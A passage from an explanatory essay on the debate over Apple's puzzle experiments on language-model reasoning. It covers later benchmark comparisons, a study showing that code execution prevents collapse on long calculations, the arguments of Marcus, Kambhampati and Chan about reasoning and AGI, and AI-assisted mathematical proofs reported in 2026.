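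*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a broader comparison of six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, and Gemini 3 Pro got over 70%. But GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. On Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro solved harder levels than the other models did. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube level, and most models failed even the easiest Sudoku.

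These results show that newer models still collapse and that success at one puzzle doesn't guarantee success at another, but they are less useful for finding the cause. Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually, while an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But they also use the p^T formula to explain why small errors lead to a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi. A model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips can therefore fail abruptly too, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to determine whether a model is following an algorithm or matching patterns.

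### With and without code

Lawsen showed in a few trials that models could write a program for Tower of Hanoi. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured how much running code helps models on a different task.

The model has to work out a hidden logical formula one term at a time. It sees the terms found so far and 32 rows of ones and zeros, each with the formula's result. It must calculate what the known terms contribute to each row, remove that, and identify which three of 12 variables make up the next term. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right less than half a percent of the time. Each known term adds more calculation, but the answer always consists of three variables.

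Koplow and colleagues tested two leading models of 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6, at high reasoning effort:

| Known terms | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 |

(Four of Sol's six failures in the last column were server errors.) Since the answer is short, the failures without code can't come from having to write out a long solution. But the intermediate work is long. With 255 known terms, roughly 130 are active in each row, so a model working by hand has to evaluate about 4,000 small expressions. It may make a mistake or give up, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

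The researchers also tested whether the models needed to run the code, or whether writing it and having a chance to revise was enough. They let two smaller Qwen3 models solve one step with code, then asked for the next step with code execution switched off. The working program and its output stayed in the prompt, and the models could revise their answer three times. Both got less than 1% right, so having the correct procedure barely helped when they had to carry it out themselves.

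This is close to what Apple found when it supplied the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, but we can't tell from it how Opus 4.8 or Sol 5.6 would do on Apple's puzzles. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these experiments that attempted one of those puzzles without tools, and Pushkin and Abbé ran it at low reasoning effort.

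## How each side used the results in arguing about AGI

Using Apple's puzzle results to forecast when AGI will arrive takes three inferences. The first is that models don't reason in a general way, because they can't carry out long procedures reliably. The second is that language models therefore won't become AGI. The third is that AGI is therefore further off than the companies building these models say. Each inference can fail even if the one before it holds.

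Shojaee and colleagues at Apple drew only the first inference, with some hedging. Their conclusions are about reasoning, and they attribute to others the view that reasoning models are a step towards general AI. Marcus drew all three inferences. Subbarao Kambhampati shares many of Marcus's doubts about the models' reasoning but hasn't dismissed the models. Chan rejected the first inference, and without it the puzzle results provide little evidence about AGI.

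### Marcus's case

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus treated the collapse as the latest example of a weakness he had described since 1998. Neural networks, which include language models, can handle new material that resembles their training data but tend to fail on material that doesn't. In 1999 he published an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extended a pattern in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. To him, a model that solves Tower of Hanoi with four disks but fails with eight had the same problem. He added that such a model misleads its users, because its success on an easy test suggests that it has a general solution when it doesn't.

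Marcus soon pointed to another example, a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro, whose designers tried to keep out leaked problems. Models scored zero on the test's hard problems. He approvingly quoted a software engineer who had called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems".

Marcus's explanation fits River Crossing better than Tower of Hanoi. Models seemed to do better on River Crossing when Chan used the puzzle's familiar names, which suggests they depended on having seen it before. In later tests on Tower of Hanoi, models handled a single move about as easily with many disks as with few, so the individual moves in a larger puzzle aren't unfamiliar. Marcus's explanation could still hold if long lists of correct moves are rare in training data, but those tests didn't check this.

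Marcus expected the objection that people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and replied that this is why people invented computers. In his view, AGI should combine human adaptability with the computing power and reliability of machines, so a system that makes mistakes on a well-understood procedure doesn't qualify, even if people make the same ones. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved the puzzle by computer in 1957. If a billion-dollar system couldn't do the same, Marcus wrote, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote".

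He still expected language models to be useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade. He also thought other kinds of neural network might succeed, especially if combined with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as ordinary programs do.

Much of this argument depends on his definition of AGI. If AGI has to be as reliable as a calculator, a model that can't carry out one procedure reliably doesn't qualify, whatever else it can do. The failures may matter less if AGI only has to match people at most intellectual work. That depends on how often such work requires hundreds of correct steps without help, which the puzzles don't measure.

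### Are the traces reasoning?

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's two lead authors, wrote to Marcus that the important points were that the algorithm didn't help the models and that, judging from their thoughts, "their process is not logical and intelligent". He said the argument didn't depend on the models' wrong answers, and that people have limits too.

Kambhampati doubts that the traces are thoughts at all. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) collect experiments on this question in *Position*, including several of their own. In one, they trained models to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found the path, so they could check whether the model's own trace was a valid search. The validity of the trace was only loosely correlated with the correctness of the path.

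Training on traces from the wrong mazes did not lower accuracy, but training on a mix of right and wrong traces did. This suggests that the models benefited more from a consistent pattern than from what the traces meant.

Trace length was no better as a guide. Models trained on complicated mazes failed when the researchers removed the walls between start and goal, even though A* solves such mazes with very little computation. The models still often wrote extremely long traces, in many cases until they reached the length limit.

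These findings support the sceptics' doubts but undercut some of Apple's evidence. If a trace doesn't record how a model reaches its answer, Apple can't infer an illogical process from an illogical trace or less effort from a shorter one. Mirzadeh's remaining evidence is that the models gave wrong answers and that giving them the algorithm didn't help. The maze models were trained specially for the experiment, so the results may not fully apply to commercial systems.

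Kambhampati drew more cautious conclusions than Marcus. He told Marcus that the models' failure to learn any one algorithm reliably was "not a complete deal killer" for using them. He thinks they learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed the limit of this ability, and that newer models had apparently pushed the limit further out, though unevenly.

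### Chan's case

Chan objected to treating reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians work by intuition, so relying on rules of thumb doesn't show that someone can't reason. He thought the useful question was how well a model's rules of thumb carry over to the problems people care about. He admitted that he almost certainly couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. He would write a script instead, as a model might, and so would fail Apple's test.

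He accepted that language models may have a real limit on how many steps they can carry out by hand, but considered this a much smaller claim than an inability to reason generally. Before calling a limit fundamental, he wanted a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, along with some reason to think researchers wouldn't overcome it. He was thinking of the late 1960s, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a neural network with a single layer can't compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), although networks with more layers can.

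The trend in 2025 was also evidence against a fixed limit. In 2020, GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers, whereas the models of 2025 could often finish software tasks that take a person an hour. Chan's employer, METR, measures the length of the tasks that models can finish, and that length had been rising.

This is good evidence that models were still improving, but it only partly answers Marcus. A model can manage longer tasks on average and still make unpredictable mistakes. Chan listed unreliability among the criticisms he took more seriously, along with models' sensitivity to the wording of a prompt and the limited time for which training compute can keep growing exponentially. He and Marcus agreed about many of the models' faults but disagreed about whether a few puzzles could show that those faults were permanent.

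### The argument over tools

Chan also asked why anyone should judge a language model without its tools. By 2025, chatbots such as ChatGPT could run code. He argued that if the question is whether AI will reach AGI, people should assess the whole system. Three Pfizer researchers, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), made a similar argument in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They accepted the collapse as a compelling finding but described it as an "agentic gap" rather than a limit on reasoning.

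In their November revision, Apple's researchers repeated, in almost the same words, Marcus's comparison with a maths exam that students must do by hand. They argued that running a ready-made program would reveal nothing about a model's own reasoning. They also cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and from outside appears to understand the language. They argued that a model could likewise use tools effectively without understanding the problem.

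The Chinese room is an awkward example for them, because the person inside carries out a long procedure perfectly. Apple asked the models to do the same, most obviously when the prompt supplied the algorithm. If someone can follow rules perfectly without understanding them, then a perfect score wouldn't have shown understanding either. The exam comparison works better for River Crossing, where the model has to find a solution. Solving large Tower of Hanoi puzzles is more like multiplying two very long numbers by hand.

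The researchers also doubted, on more practical grounds, that a model could write complex code or coordinate several tools if it couldn't reliably carry out a sequence of steps by itself. Later evidence is against this, since the leading models that Koplow and colleagues tested did badly on long calculations by hand but well when they used code.

Marcus took the models' success with code as a vindication, because he has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, and code is symbolic. It is fair to call a language model that runs code neurosymbolic, but this weakens his forecast about AGI. It means companies were already building the kind of system he recommended, so the limits of the model alone are weak evidence of how far off AGI is. Marcus replied that such a combination must work reliably and in general, and that nobody had achieved this yet.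 He may have been right, but Apple's experiments can't support him on that point because they excluded tools.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had little interest in whether they would lead to AGI. He cared whether they were useful once people understood their limitations, and he found reasoning models more interesting when combined with tools. Marcus replied that the models being somewhat useful didn't stop him from addressing "misguided claims of imminent AGI".

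### Forecasts in 2025

Marcus disputed that AGI was close but gave no date of his own in these essays. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, many people came to expect AGI soon, but in the second half of 2025 their forecasts moved to later dates than they had given before those models appeared.

Apple's paper came out in June, so the timing suggests it could have had an effect. But Wiblin considers swings in mood, confusion and a series of unexpected research results as possible explanations, and the timing alone can't distinguish the paper's effect from that of other events in those months.

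### The proofs of 2026

New mathematical results have undercut the claim that language models solve only familiar problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in a single attempt. De Toffoli and Duede list later results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*: a proof from OpenAI in September that settled the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, hundreds more in October, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have memorised the solutions.

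The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

In October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's unreleased system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that wouldn't work outside mathematics. This is more open than his verdict of June 2025, although OpenAI had disclosed too little for him to know what kind of system he was judging.

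Marcus (2026) was firmer about the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he called it amazing but said it was no sign that AGI had arrived, since Alpöge had guided the models for months. The models also relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics, and fields such as medicine have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

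Lean catches a bad step in a proof before later steps build on it, roughly as voting did for Tower of Hanoi. The Riemann proof therefore shows how much a system can achieve with such checks, which supports Chan's view that the whole system is what counts. It doesn't show that a model can get through millions of steps unaided.

The unit distance result is harder to attribute to Lean. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had used outside methods, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that it reasons as a person would, and that people don't use Lean when they reason. But OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning trace, so outsiders can't check his claim against the original.

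Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Marcus. In a post quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. Both men think checkable answers explain much of the success, but they disagree about how much important work outside mathematics has such answers. Yudkowsky also noted that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, about nine years too late.

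### Apple's result a year later

Marcus's demand for reliability is harder to judge from the proofs, because a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. He complained in October that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its failure rate. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group had published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

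In the same article, Bubeck called Apple's results "wrong". He attributed them to a training quirk in obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article gives no test results to support this, and Koplow and colleagues' experiment suggests that long calculations by hand were still difficult for some leading models in 2026. Apple did not make its researchers available to the magazine.

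Kambhampati told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times", but he hasn't adopted OpenAI's explanation of the successes. He calls what models do "approximate retrieval", and his working hypothesis is that it lies between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He argues that models improve fastest in mathematics and coding because developers can check the answers and train on the steps that led to correct ones. This could explain both the collapse and the proofs, but we can't use it to predict which problems models will remain unable to solve.
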